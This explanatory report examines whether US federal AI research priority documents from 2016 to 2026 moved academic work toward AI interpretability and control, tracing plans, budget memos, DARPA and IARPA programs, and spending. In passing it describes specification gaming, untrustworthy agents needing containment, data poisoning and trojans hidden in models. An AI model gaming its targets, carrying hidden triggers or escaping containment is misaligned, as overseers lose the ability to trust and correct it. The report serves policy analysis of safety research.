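# Do US federal research priority documents move academic work toward AI control?

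## What federal research priority documents are, and what they mean by AI control

A federal research priority document is a plan or memo in which the White House names the research that US government agencies should favor. It provides no money itself. Since 2016 the White House has used such documents to call for research on the safety of AI systems, and lately on AI interpretability and AI control. AI interpretability is research on making the behavior and inner workings of AI systems understandable to people. AI control is research on keeping those systems within the bounds that people set. The federal government is the largest funder of research at American universities, but professors and students may not take up the subjects the White House names. There are many administrative steps between a memo and the research itself, and researchers have their own reasons for choosing what to study.

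Two series of documents matter most here. The National AI Research and Development (R&D) Strategic Plan is a government-wide research plan that the White House issued in 2016 and updated in 2019 and 2023. The White House also issues an R&D priorities memo every year, which tells agencies what research to favor in their next budget requests.

### Who writes them

Two White House offices write the memo together. The Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) advises the president on science, and the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) puts together the budget that the president proposes to Congress. Blevins (2023) explains in *The Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP)*, a report for members of Congress, that OSTP first asks the agencies for recommendations, working groups from several agencies settle who will do what, and the two offices then draft the memo. It usually appears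 in August, while agencies are preparing their budget proposals, according to FABBS's *White House Issues FY27 Science and Technology Priorities* (2025), a notice from a federation of behavioral and brain science societies.

Agency staff write the strategic plan under the National Science and Technology Council, a cabinet-level body that coordinates federal science policy. An official of the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the computer science done at universities, and the head of the intelligence agencies' research funding arm co-chaired the task force behind the first plan, *The National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2016). The task force drew partly on data that OMB had requested from every agency investing in information technology research. Twenty-seven people wrote the *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development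 Strategic Plan 2023 Update* (2023), including ten from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and one from NSF.

The people who help set the priorities often work beside the people who run the programs, and sometimes they are the same people. If an agency puts out a call for proposals on AI safety a year after a plan names AI safety, the plan may have caused the call, or the agency's staff may have had the call in mind when they wrote the plan.

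### What force they have

On paper, federal research priority documents bind agencies very little. The latest memo from the heads of OSTP and OMB, *Ushering in a New Golden Age of American Innovation* (Kratsios and Vought, 2026), offers priorities for agencies "to consider, as appropriate." The National Science and Technology Council's 2016 plan "does not define specific research agendas for individual Federal agencies"; each agency remains free to pursue its own priorities within its mission and budget. The director of OSTP cannot move money either. Under the U.S. Code, the director advises the president and helps OMB review agencies' research budgets. According to an older Congressional Research Service report, *Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP)*, some experts think the National Science and Technology Council has too little authority over the agencies it coordinates.

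The memo has some leverage through OMB. Blevins explains that agencies send their proposed budgets to OMB without showing them to OSTP first, but OSTP then works with OMB to check whether the proposals fit the president's priorities, and gives agencies feedback while they negotiate. An agency head who ignores the memo breaks no rule but may face harder budget negotiations that autumn.

In July 2026 the White House added a firmer requirement when Kratsios and Vought gave every agency with at least $3 billion in research funding 90 days to submit an action plan. The plans cover funding practices, such as longer grants, prizes and faster review, but not the choice of research subjects, which stays in the ordinary budget process.

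Congress gave agencies standing instructions by statute in the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, which became law in January 2021. According to the House Science Committee's hearing charter *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026), the Act directed NSF to fund AI research and education and NIST to write a voluntary framework for managing AI risks. The Act also made the strategic plan a legal requirement. Under the U.S. Code, an interagency committee must write a plan with goals, priorities and metrics, update it at least every three years, propose a coordinated AI budget to OMB each year and report the spending to Congress. The list of topics for the plan includes safety, in the same line as ethics, bias and the environment.

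That is a duty to have a plan, and it does not oblige any agency to fund a topic because the plan names it. The next edition may also be late, since three years had passed from the 2023 update by May 2026. The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), a broad policy program for AI, had recommended a new edition. In August 2026, The Next Web's *White House tech strategy leaves open-weight AI off its critical list* (2026) mentioned an AI plan that OSTP "still owes," probably this one.

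Federal research money comes from appropriations, the annual laws in which Congress decides what each agency may spend. The United States has no central research fund. Each agency draws up its own research budget, OMB revises it, and Congress then funds research through nine of the twelve regular spending bills, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research and Development (R&D) Funding* (2025). Congress often disagrees with the president. For fiscal year 2026, the White House asked for $181.4 billion in research funding, about 6 percent less than its estimate for the year before, with 2 percent of the total going to NSF. Congress largely kept core research funding in place, according to the mechanical engineers' society ASME in *Trump Administration FY 2027 Budget Request Reiterates Proposals for Research Cuts*.

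### From document to paper

A priority must pass through several steps before it changes academic work through grants, and it can be dropped at any of them. The agency may leave the subject out of its budget request, or OMB may cut it. Congress tends to appropriate money to broad accounts, so agency staff usually still have to choose this subject, among many, for a solicitation, which is a published call for research proposals on a stated subject. (A request for information, or RFI, looks similar, but the agency is only asking for comments or statements of capability and offers no funding.) Researchers must then think the call worth a proposal, and reviewers must like what they send. If they do, an award pays for students' time and training, and papers follow when the work succeeds.

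Losses multiply across the seven links. For illustration, if each link passed on four-fifths of the influence it received, about a fifth of the original influence would reach the end.

The chain is also slow. Fiscal year 2028, the subject of the July 2026 memo, begins in October 2027. If a solicitation and its review take most of a year and the research takes another, the first papers would come out in 2029. A doctoral student who started on such a grant in 2028 would finish around 2033. White House priorities change faster than that. In September 2025, Vought and Kratsios (2025) asked agencies in *Fiscal Year (FY) 2027 Administration Research and Development Budget Priorities* to emphasize interpretability, controllability and adversarial robustness in AI. Ten months later, the pair's next memo mentioned none of the three, and fiscal year 2027, the first whose budget the earlier memo could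 have shaped, had not yet begun.

The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) audits the plan's 103 recommendations and offers evidence on where priorities stall. By late August 2026 the administration had completed a public output for seven of them and partly implemented 54. Another nine were in progress, and the auditors could not verify the remaining 33 from public records. Progress was greatest where an agency could satisfy a recommendation by issuing a document, and weaker where it needed appropriations, construction or the agreement of others. The audit covers energy, exports and many other areas as well as research, so these counts are not a completion rate for research priorities. Still, the pattern is consistent with the chain described here, in which agencies need little money for the early links but depend on funding for the later ones.

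The first link can work even for a document with no recommendations. In its budget request for fiscal year 2026, for example, NSF supported its case for shared computing and data by citing the RFI for a new strategic plan. The citation may not have changed the request, since an agency that already wants something will naturally cite any recent White House document that supports it.

Grants are one of several routes by which a document could reach researchers:

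- **Money:** a grant pays for work that its holder could not otherwise afford.
- **A signal to agencies:** program staff may issue a call on a subject because the White House has named it, using funds they already have.
- **A signal to researchers:** scientists may read a priority as a forecast of where grants will be, and move before any solicitation appears.
- **Training:** students who learn a subject on a grant may stay in it for a career.
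- **Computing power:** university groups often lack the hardware to study large models, and the National AI Research Resource, a federal program that lends it, has supported more than 600 research teams by the Wilson Center's account.
- **Shared benchmarks:** common tests let a newcomer show progress that others will recognize.

The signal to researchers skips most of the chain, costs the government almost nothing, and is the hardest of the six to observe.

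### Interpretability, control and robustness

Federal documents mostly use these terms without defining them. *AI Forge*, the research guide for a program that the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) is running with NSF and a center at NIST, defines interpretability as giving people a way to understand how AI systems behave, why they decide as they do and what effects they have. This includes work on a model's internal mechanisms and black-box work that studies only its inputs and outputs. The guide defines adversarial robustness as a system's ability to keep working as intended under deliberate attack, for instance by someone who has planted corrupted files in its training data.

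Federal agencies and specialists use "AI control" differently. DARPA uses the term for techniques for building AI systems that "reliably execute human intent." This includes specifying goals properly, preventing unintended behavior, correcting a system quickly and keeping human oversight workable as systems grow more capable. The House Science Committee describes control even more loosely, as ensuring that AI systems remain in human control. By either description, nearly any work that makes an AI system more dependable could qualify.

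Specialists in AI safety usually use "control" more narrowly, to mean ways of using an AI system safely even if it is untrustworthy and might be working against the people using it. Control in this sense is meant for cases where alignment, the attempt to give a system the right aims, may have failed without anyone noticing. Training a model to stop and ask for guidance when it is unsure is control research in DARPA's sense, but most specialists would call it alignment.

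DARPA's guide contains both. One of its five control challenges is secure containment for AI agents, for which DARPA tells researchers to assume that the agent "may not be inherently trustworthy" because its learned goals may diverge from what its operator intends. That is close to the specialist idea. Another challenge is provenance, meaning records of where a system's code, data and components came from. This is useful engineering, but much of it would be needed even if every model reliably did what its operator intended. The number of federal "AI control" projects could therefore rise steeply without the narrower field growing.

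### What would count as a change

Redirection means that researchers change the questions they work on, while relabelling means that they only describe existing work in a funder's current vocabulary. A group that has spent years estimating how uncertain image classifiers are would be relabelling if its next proposal called the same project "controllability." Redirection would be dropping image classifiers to study whether people can catch an AI agent that hides its mistakes. A doctoral student who takes up interpretability because a grant was open, and would otherwise have studied databases, also counts as redirected, since the field has gained a person. Titles and abstracts are weak evidence of redirection because they are the first things a relabeller changes. Methods, experiments, collaborators and cited literature are harder to fake.

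Additionality is the share of funded work that would not have been done without the funding. If an agency pays for twenty projects, and the researchers would have done twelve of them with other money, additionality is eight in twenty, or 40 percent. High additionality does not imply redirection, because a grant may let a laboratory do more of what it already did. Redirection can also happen without a grant, if researchers change topics in response to a signal.

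The 2016 plan targeted areas that industry was unlikely to fund. Kratsios and Vought make a similar test explicit for late-stage development, where agencies proposing a large expansion must explain why the work "would not occur absent Federal support." They ask for no such explanation for basic research.

All of these ideas depend on a counterfactual, an estimate of what would have happened without the document. Interpretability research might grow after a plan names it because companies are hiring, because students are interested in a new model, or because free software has made experiments cheaper. Suppose that papers on a named subject rise from 100 a year to 300, while papers on a similar subject that no document named rise from 100 to 280. By this comparison, the document accounts for at most 20 of the 200 additional papers, and even that assumes the two subjects are otherwise alike.

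Researchers can also influence the plan. Before the 2023 update, OSTP asked for public comments and received more than 60 responses from researchers, professional societies and others. According to the National Science and Technology Council, most raised either the safety and security of AI or its ethical and social effects. Some of the people the plan might have steered were therefore already asking for the priorities it later set.

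The best comparison would follow similar researchers, some with funding and some without. Kratsios and Vought have asked agencies to build data systems that track award winners and "near-miss applicants," people whose proposals fell just short. If agencies build them, an evaluator could check whether the near-miss applicants took up the subject anyway. That would measure the effect of an award, but not the effect of the document itself, which both groups could have read before they applied.

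## What the documents said about safety, interpretability and control from 2016 to 2026

All three editions of the National AI R&D Strategic Plan, the 2025 AI Action Plan and the September 2025 budget memo named some form of AI safety, interpretability or control as a research priority. None of these documents set aside money for that work, gave it a deadline or specified how to measure its progress. Only the Action Plan named an agency to lead it. The July 2026 memo left the subject out.

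| Document | Safety-related research it covered | Lead agency | Sum, deadline or measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Science and Technology Council, 2016 plan | Explainability, trust, verification, security, long-term safety and value alignment | None | None |
| National Science and Technology Council, 2019 update | The same subjects, with more on attacks and containment | None | None |
| National Science and Technology Council, 2023 update | Testing, safe interaction with people, security, long-term risks | None | Seven measures for AI in general, none for safety |
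| White House, July 2025 AI Action Plan | Interpretability, control, adversarial robustness | DARPA | None |
| Vought and Kratsios, September 2025 memo | Interpretability, controllability, steerability, adversarial robustness | None | None |
| Kratsios and Vought, July 2026 memo | None of these | None | None |

### The 2016 plan

The fourth of seven strategies in the National Science and Technology Council's first plan was to make AI systems safe and secure. The plan gave four reasons why this would be hard. AI systems encounter more situations than anyone can test in advance. Some keep learning after release, which makes their behavior hard to predict. Programmers may fail to turn what they want into instructions a computer can follow, a problem the plan called goal misspecification. And people respond to the same system in different ways, which can affect its safety.

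The task force wanted more research on explainability, trust, security against attack, and verification and validation, which means checking that a system meets its specification and its users' needs. It wanted systems that could explain their own results to the people using them, such as a doctor who has to justify a diagnosis. Many interpretability researchers now want to inspect a model's internal mechanisms directly, without relying on the model's own explanations. A laboratory that built explanation tools for hospitals in 2017 was following the plan's recommendations but may have added little to the study of how models work inside.

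The strategy closed with a paragraph on long-term safety and value alignment. The task force was concerned here with "recursive self-improvement," in which software makes substantial changes to itself without human programmers. It called for research on four things:

- designs in which a system monitors itself for departures from its designers' original goals;
- ways of confining a system during evaluation;
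- value learning, in which a system infers what its users want;
- values that provably survive when a system modifies itself.

Confinement and monitoring are close to AI control in the narrow sense specialists use, while the other two items belong to alignment. The first federal AI research plan therefore described something like control years before any system clearly needed it.

The task force took much of this from researchers. It began work in June 2016 and published in October. The references include *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a list of research problems that Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and four colleagues had released that June, and a research agenda by Stuart Russell, Daniel Dewey and Max Tegmark. So some scientists were already working on these problems when the White House named them.

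The plan also gave agencies little to act on. The government had spent about $1.1 billion on unclassified AI research in 2015, but the task force did not estimate how much of that went to safety or propose how much should. It made two formal recommendations, neither of which singled out safety: a framework to coordinate AI research across agencies and a study of the AI research workforce.

### The 2019 and 2023 updates

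The first Trump administration kept the safety strategy. It asked for public comments in 2018 and received nearly 50 responses. According to the National Science and Technology Council, none of them asked for any of the seven strategies to be removed. The Council reprinted the 2016 text on safety, including the long-term paragraph word for word, and added new material before it.

Most of the new material was about attacks on AI systems. An attacker can alter an input so that a system misreads it, corrupt the training data so that the system learns the wrong thing, or query a model in ways that expose private information from its training data. The Council acknowledged that technical solutions to these problems "remain elusive." It also called for methods of containing AI that keep up with its growing capability, and for "control frameworks" and benchmarks to assess the safety of more powerful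 systems.

The update had firmer budget backing than the 2016 plan. In February 2019 President Trump had signed an executive order whose first directive was for agencies to prioritize AI research in their annual budgets. But the order covered AI as a whole, so an agency could comply by funding AI research unrelated to safety, such as work on weather forecasting. The Council described trustworthy AI as a critical issue that required federal investment, but didn't propose an amount or assign the work to anyone. It also listed programs that agencies had started since 2016, several of them on defending AI systems against attack.

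In 2023, under President Biden, the National Science and Technology Council rewrote the strategy and used stronger language about the dangers. It warned of "the existential risk associated with the development of artificial general intelligence," meaning AI with abilities about as broad as a person's. It also described specification gaming, in which a system learns to meet a numerical target without doing the task the target was supposed to measure.

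The team gave a stronger warning but dropped the four long-term research problems from the earlier editions, writing only that the long-term risks were hard to quantify and needed more research. A program officer looking for a long-term safety topic to fund would have found more options in the 2016 text.

The team was more specific about nearer-term problems. It asked how much testing is enough before deploying a system whose behavior nobody can fully explain. It recommended work on formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to check that software meets its specification, and on testing large systems with many interacting parts. It also wanted researchers outside the few organizations that can afford to build very large models to have tools for analyzing them. This may have been the strategy's most important passage for universities, which often lack access to such models.

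The 2023 update was the first edition to propose measures of progress, as the National AI Initiative Act required. Agencies were to report how much they invested in AI research and education, how many programs they ran jointly, how many testbeds they supported, and how much funding, data and use the National AI Research Resource attracted. None of these seven measures concerns safety, so an agency could improve its results while cutting its safety research to nothing, for example if it doubled its spending on crop imaging.

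### Interpretability and control in 2025

In April 2025 the second Trump administration issued a request for information asking the public how to rewrite the 2023 plan, with a focus on the federal government's particular role in AI research over the next three to five years. The request assigned no work to any agency.

The AI Action Plan followed in July, with a dedicated section on interpretability, control and robustness. The White House argues there, mostly on practical grounds, that developers often cannot explain why a large language model produced a particular output. They therefore cannot easily predict what it will do next, which makes advanced AI hard to use in defense and other settings where lives are at stake.

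The section recommends that DARPA lead a technology program on the three subjects, together with NSF and NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It also recommends that the next strategic plan prioritize basic research on them, and that several agencies organize a hackathon in which academics would test AI systems for transparency, effectiveness and security weaknesses. The White House gave no budget or date for any of these, but it had finally made one agency, DARPA, responsible for leading a program. DARPA's AI Forge program came out of that recommendation.

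The reasons given for the research changed between 2016 and 2025. In 2016 the task force worried that a system's goals might drift from its designers' goals, and in 2023 the writing team raised the possibility of existential risk. In 2025 the White House mainly presented unpredictability as an obstacle to using AI. A study of why a model gives wrong answers would serve any of these purposes. Research on value learning, or on systems that rewrite themselves, fits the 2025 reasoning less well, and the White House did not ask for it in the section.

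Two months later Vought and Kratsios made "the interpretability, controllability, and steerability of AI systems" one of four areas of emphasis for basic AI research in their memo on priorities for fiscal year 2027. The other three were new AI architectures, techniques that need less data, and robustness and security. Steerability presumably means how easily people can direct what a system does. AI is one of six technologies under the first of the memo's five budget priorities. Vought and Kratsios also asked for better methods of evaluating AI systems.

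An agency could cite this list in its budget request to support funding for interpretability, but it would follow the memo just as closely if it funded data-efficient AI instead. The memo's AI paragraph does not contain the word "safety".

### The July 2026 memo

The Genesis Mission, a government-wide effort to use AI to speed up scientific research, began two months after the September 2025 memo. Its stated aim is to double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade. Officials were already turning their attention to AI for science when the mission began. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Unveils the Genesis Mission* (2025) describes the Action Plan as a set of "nearly a hundred Federal actions" and highlights its policies on AI-enabled science and scientific data sets. That emphasis is natural in a fact sheet about AI for science,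 but the next budget memo had it too.

In that memo, for fiscal year 2028, Kratsios and Vought told agencies to treat the Genesis Mission as "a central R&D priority." They asked for work on AI as a scientific instrument, AI models trained for particular sciences, data for training those models, and laboratories that AI systems can help run. They did not mention interpretability, adversarial robustness or the control of AI systems. They used the word "control" several times, but to refer to the control of light, quantum systems and complex engineered systems, and once to the autonomous control of large experiments by AI.

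The Genesis Mission also received administrative support that safety research never had. It has a numerical goal and a deadline, and Kratsios and Vought asked agencies to note their proposed contributions in their budget submissions. Their memo also sets dates for returning Americans to the Moon and demonstrating commercial fusion power. Setting a dated target is harder for interpretability than for a Moon landing, but the White House could easily have added a reporting requirement in 2025 and did not.

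The memo also contains a possible argument against federal spending on AI safety. Kratsios and Vought described the Genesis Mission as an alternative to "crowding subfields of AI research where private capital is already abundant." Officials who believe AI companies already fund interpretability could use this reasoning to leave it to them. However, Kratsios and Vought did not name the subfields, and they also told agencies to prioritize AI work that "industry is unlikely to pursue on its own." Independent tests of companies' safety methods might well qualify, because a company has less reason to pay for research that could embarrass it. Officials could therefore use the memo to argue for or against funding safety research, depending on whether they consider the whole field or particular projects.

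Other parts of the memo could help university safety researchers without naming them. Kratsios and Vought encouraged agencies to give computer science a larger share of research money, and they listed statistics, methods for quantifying uncertainty, and the mathematics of optimization and control among the foundations to support. They also asked for wider access to advanced computing for students and small teams. An interpretability group could apply under any of these headings, but so could thousands of groups working on other topics.

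The omission is best read as a drop in priority for interpretability and control. Kratsios and Vought did not tell agencies to stop funding either, and the Action Plan's recommendations still stand. But an agency preparing its fiscal year 2028 budget can no longer cite that year's memo to defend a new program on either subject, and it has a strong reason to describe whatever it does propose as AI for science.

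### The missing strategic plan

A new strategic plan could restore the priority, as the Action Plan recommended. The administration set out in 2025 to rewrite the plan, but OSTP does not appear to have published a new edition by early December 2026, so the 2023 update remains the latest.

Three documents give researchers different accounts of the government's priorities. The 2023 plan lists existential risk as a research subject. The Action Plan does not, but it devotes a section to interpretability and control. The newest memo mentions none of these three subjects.

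### How much weight the wording can bear

These documents are good evidence of what officials were willing to endorse, and for how long. Security against attack appears most consistently, in every document from October 2016 to September 2025, under three presidents. Explainability and interpretability also appear throughout this period, although in 2023 the writing team moved explainability mainly into the strategy on ethics. Value learning does not appear after 2019, and existential risk appears only in 2023.

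This unevenness helps test whether such documents influence research. Over the course of a doctorate begun in 2017, the White House kept adversarial attacks among its research priorities but dropped value learning from the plan. If researchers follow official priorities, work on attacks should have grown faster than work on value learning, other things being equal. But military agencies and companies had their own reasons to care about attacks, so faster growth alone would not show that the documents caused it.

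Repetition can also be weak evidence of commitment. The Council's decision to reprint a paragraph in 2019 shows only that nobody objected strongly enough to remove it. Priorities can also change under the same official. Michael Kratsios signed the cover letter of the 2019 update, which included the paragraph on value alignment. He also signed the memo that named interpretability and, ten months later, the one that omitted it.

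We cannot tell from the documents' wording whether it led an agency to change its budget or a professor to change projects. A single phrase might have had a large effect if a well-placed program officer was looking for a reason to act, even if a priority that stayed the same throughout had none.

### From "artificial" to "super" intelligence

On September 29, 2026, President Trump signed an order telling agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence," or SI, in their letters, websites, reports and policy documents. The order gives the new term the same legal meaning as the old one (Stanciuc, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*, 2026). Existing rules, contracts and grants are exempt. Kratsios had 60 days, until late November, to draft a fuller definition for Congress. The name change therefore had a responsible official and a deadline, which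 the budget memos had not given to interpretability.

NSF is complying, but inconsistently. Its main web page on the subject, *Super Intelligence*, has a notice that the agency is updating its communications to use the new term. However, the page's link for finding "funding in SI" still searches for "artificial intelligence," and the research institutes it lists are still called National AI Research Institutes. Other agencies are just as inconsistent. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, found that the Department of Energy had announced new awards to advance "Super Intelligence" for science, but half of the 12 projects it listed from its Office of Science had "AI" in their names.

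The change makes federal documents harder to interpret. Giella notes that in the AI industry, superintelligence usually means a hypothetical system that goes beyond human abilities, and some researchers study how people could keep control of one. Under the order, the term covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions toward goals that people have set, including spam filters. If an agency now asks for proposals on "safe super intelligence," applicants will not be able to tell from the title which meaning the agency intends.

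The new term also makes research harder to count. Suppose NSF makes 40 awards a year on AI safety, and after the order half of the new award descriptions say "SI safety" instead. A search for "AI safety" would find only 20 awards, and federal support would seem to have halved even though the number of awards was the same. Anyone tracking awards across September 2026 will have to search for both terms.

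But the order could also help show how readily researchers repeat a funder's vocabulary when nobody requires them to, which is usually hard to study. The order binds agencies but not applicants, so researchers can choose which term to use in a grant proposal. If they change only the term, they are relabelling their work. The share of university proposals that adopt "super intelligence" over the next year would give a rough measure of this willingness to repeat a funder's vocabulary.

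## Agency records: programs and budgets after the 2016, 2019 and 2023 plans

If the strategic plans changed what agencies fund, new AI safety programs should have followed them, and spending on AI safety should have grown. Agencies started several such programs after the 2016 plan. But DARPA gave other reasons for starting its own, and three of the best-known programs were already public when the 2019 plan came out. Total AI spending has grown, but the published figures do not list safety research separately.

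### What the agencies started

The plans date from October 2016, June 2019 and May 2023. Below are seven federal efforts related to AI safety, trustworthiness or robustness, with their timing relative to the plans. Explainable AI and Safe Learning-Enabled Systems have longer histories and are discussed later.

| Program | First announced | Nearest plan | Money and awards | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
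| Assured Autonomy (DARPA) | August 2017 | 10 months after the 2016 plan | $33.2 million for fiscal years 2018 and 2019; $25.6 million requested for 2020 | Software tools, test flights, a research community |
| AI Next (DARPA) | September 2018 | 9 months before the 2019 update | More than $2 billion over several years, for new and existing programs | An umbrella for many programs |
| TrojAI (IARPA) | December 2018 | 6 months before the 2019 update | IARPA does not publish program budgets | A public contest, still running in 2024 |
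| GARD (DARPA) | January 2019 | 5 months before the 2019 update | Several research awards and one for testing planned; no sum fixed in advance | Public testbed, tools and data |
| Fairness in AI (NSF and Amazon) | March 2019 | 3 months before the 2019 update | Up to $20 million, half from Amazon | Three rounds of awards |
| National AI Research Institutes (NSF and partners) | Fiscal year 2019 | First institutes a year after the 2019 update | 25 institutes by mid-2023; $118.5 million in fiscal year 2023 | Still making awards in 2025 |
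| TRAILS, one of those institutes | May 2023 | 19 days before the 2023 update | One award of $20 million | A multi-year award |

DARPA's Assured Autonomy program tried to guarantee the safety of machines that learn, such as driverless vehicles and drones. Existing safety standards were written for systems that stop learning once they enter service. DARPA (2017) also warned that proving a learning machine safe by physical testing alone could take millions of tests, perhaps over decades. It wanted tools that could check a design mathematically and keep checking the machine in use. A program summary, *Assured Autonomy (Briefing Charts)*, lists a software toolbox, AI safety workshops, a neural network verification competition and a new research community among the results. The program's researchers also built a system that warns landing aircraft of objects on the runway. The system made no errors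 in eight test flights, according to the National Science and Technology Council's *2020–2024 Progress Report* (2024).

DARPA's GARD program dealt with attackers who fool a model by tampering with its inputs or training data. The main measure in its solicitation, *Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD)* (2019), was the share of lost accuracy that a defense recovers. Suppose an image classifier is right 90 percent of the time, and an attack cuts this to 10 percent. A defense that brings accuracy back to 70 percent recovers 60 of the 80 lost points, for a score of 0.75. DARPA wanted scores above 0.3 in the first of three phases, 0.7 in the second and 0.95 in the third.

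DARPA also required the theory teams to write papers, so a university group that won an award had to publish on the subject. This requirement directed researchers far more than a strategic plan could.

TrojAI is a program of the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies. A trojan here is a hidden behavior that an attacker plants in a model during training and that appears only when the input contains a trigger the attacker chose. Cleaning the training data is one defense, but IARPA notes that developers now often use public data sets too large to secure, or adapt models that someone else trained. TrojAI researchers therefore look for trojans in finished models.

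That is the closest any of the seven comes to AI control in the specialists' narrow sense, because the investigator assumes that a model may contain something hidden. But the suspected source is an outside attacker rather than the model's own learned goals. DARPA excluded "agent models" from GARD unless a method from that field helped with GARD's specific problem. Fairness in AI dealt mainly with discrimination by algorithms. Researchers at TRAILS, which the University of Maryland leads, study trust in AI and public participation in governing it.

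### Which came first

A simple way to test whether a plan prompted a program is to check whether the program began after the plan and whether the agency cited the plan in its call for proposals. DARPA's GARD program is a good first case because it has a series of dated documents.

In February 2018, DARPA asked for $9 million to start a program called Adversarial AI for RF, which would protect military AI systems from deception, especially in electronic warfare. In its budget request, *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2018), DARPA argued that rival countries were also developing AI, so American forces had to expect attacks on theirs. That October, in slides on its AI strategy, DARPA (2018) promised several new calls for proposals within 12 months and named adversarial AI as one of four research topics. GARD was public by January 2019, when Nextgov reported on it in *The Pentagon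 Wants to Stop Enemies From 'Poisoning' AI* (2019). The White House published its updated plan in June and listed GARD and TrojAI among the things agencies had done since 2016.

So the 2019 update cannot have caused GARD. Preparing the update probably didn't either, since the White House did not ask for public comments on a new plan until late September 2018, months after DARPA first budgeted for adversarial AI.

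The Nextgov story appeared in January 2019, before President Trump's executive order on AI research. DARPA posted the formal GARD solicitation on February 12, one day after the order, so those two dates alone could make the order look like the cause.

The 2016 plan is harder to rule out as an influence on GARD. It named security against attack as a priority more than two years before GARD, which left plenty of time to design a program. But DARPA never mentions the plan in the technical sections of the solicitation. It justifies the program by saying that attacks were improving faster than defenses, that most defenses worked only against particular attacks, and that nobody had a good theory of why models were vulnerable. University and company researchers had produced most of those findings, so the influence here seems to have run from researchers to the agency.

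DARPA announced Assured Autonomy ten months after the 2016 plan, but the announcement cited a different document, a 2016 report on autonomy by the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon. The subject was also partly in DARPA's budget already. In May 2017, the agency was planning research on "predictable and trustable autonomous operations" for the following year under Explainable AI, a program it had recently renamed. Because program names change more often than the work they cover, counting new names would exaggerate how much changed after a plan.

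The National AI Research Institutes have the clearest link to a federal plan. NSF invited the first proposals in the months after the 2019 update, and its early solicitations for the program cite the update's first strategy, long-term investment in AI research, rather than its strategy on safety. Most of the institutes apply AI to other fields, such as farming and chemistry. The TRAILS institute is closer to the safety strategy, but NSF announced it on May 4, 2023, after a long competition, and the White House did not release the 2023 update until May 23.

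Three of the seven efforts, TrojAI, GARD and Fairness in AI, became public in roughly the six months before the 2019 update. We would expect this timing if officials wrote the update partly by collecting what their agencies were already doing. The efforts and the update may also share a cause, because researchers had spent several years showing how easily people could fool image classifiers, which would have worried both program managers and the officials who wrote the plan.

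Citations are weak evidence of whether a White House plan influenced an agency. A DARPA program manager has to persuade superiors that a technical problem is important and solvable, and a White House plan doesn't help much with that, so a missing citation is poor evidence that nobody read the plan. NSF officials have reason to cite any White House document that supports their budget, so a citation from them is poor evidence that the plan changed what they funded. DARPA's earlier budget requests are better evidence because they show the idea developing inside the agency before the publication of the plan that supposedly prompted it.

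### The government's own progress reports

The White House has twice published its own account of what agencies did under the plans. The Networking and Information Technology Research and Development program (NITRD), which coordinates federal computing research, published the first, the *2016–2019 Progress Report*, in November 2019. The report covers 23 agencies and, according to the trade publication MeriTalk, describes their activities as "responsive to and well-aligned with" the national plan.

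A program is aligned with a plan if it fits one of the plan's headings, but it is responsive to the plan only if the agency would have done something else without it. The report's method cannot show that the agency would have acted differently.

NITRD sorted the agencies' work under the eight strategies of the 2019 update, which was then only five months old, so most of the work must have begun before it. The eighth strategy, on partnerships with companies, was not in the 2016 plan, so agencies were credited with progress on a priority that the White House had not yet set when they started. The headings are also so broad that an editor could have sorted the same programs under them even if the White House had never written a plan. "Make long-term investments in AI research," for example, could describe almost any grant in the field.

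The agencies also helped write the report that assessed their own work. Henry Kautz, who ran the NSF division that funds much of the country's academic AI research, told colleagues that his staff were "deeply involved in creating this report," according to UCD4IDS's *Federal Progress Report on Advancing AI R&D* (2019), a post by a data science group at the University of California, Davis. The staff knew the programs best, but they had no reason to point out that a program would have gone ahead without a federal plan.

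C4ISRNET, a defense technology outlet, called the 40-page report "a glowing evaluation" that was light on detail about how agencies were making AI fairer. It also cited a security example, in which NSF-funded researchers repeatedly broke several defenses for neural networks. This work was valuable and can fairly be called federal progress on AI security. But to credit the plan, we would need to know when NSF made the grant, what the researchers were doing before, and whether the proposal would have succeeded in 2015.

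The second report, from July 2024, has the same problem. The National Science and Technology Council covers four years of work and calls the result "a comprehensive response to the 2023 Strategic Plan update," although that update was 14 months old. Its examples under the safety strategy include Assured Autonomy, which began in 2017, and TrojAI, which IARPA announced in 2018. The Council put GARD, one of the government's main efforts on adversarial robustness, under the strategy on shared data sets because GARD's researchers had released a public testbed, so a count of only the programs under "safety" would miss it.

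The safety heading in the same chapter is broad. Eleven of the 21 agencies claim work under it, including software that detects doctored video, tests of military image recognition, secure handling of medical data and an evaluation of safety policy at the Department of Veterans Affairs. This work may be worthwhile, but very little of it would help anyone understand or control an advanced AI system.

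Still, the reports are useful as inventories of programs that an outsider might not find. The Council remarks on the "noteworthy continuity" of federal AI strategy across administrations. That continuity could mean that the plans mostly described stable programs, or that the plans kept those programs stable. A more informative report would give each program's start date and its budget before and after the plan, and list the priorities that no agency had taken up.

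### How much the government spends on AI research

Before 2019 the government had no standard way of counting AI research. The February 2019 executive order required a consistent count, and NITRD responded by creating an AI budget category aligned with the strategies in the 2019 update. The requirement that agencies report their AI research under this new label may be the clearest effect of any of these documents on agency records.

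NITRD explains that the count has two parts. "Core AI" is research mainly about AI. The "crosscut" is AI research that agencies report under another heading, such as robotics or data management. In fiscal year 2023, core AI made up about 61 percent of the total.

| Fiscal year | Stage | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Estimate in the 2016 plan | About $1.1 billion |
| 2022 | Request | About $1.7 billion |
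| 2023 | Request | $1.8 billion |
| 2023 | Actual | $3.12 billion |
| 2024 | Request | $3.1 billion |
| 2024 | Enacted | $2.98 billion |
| 2025 | Request | $3.32 billion |

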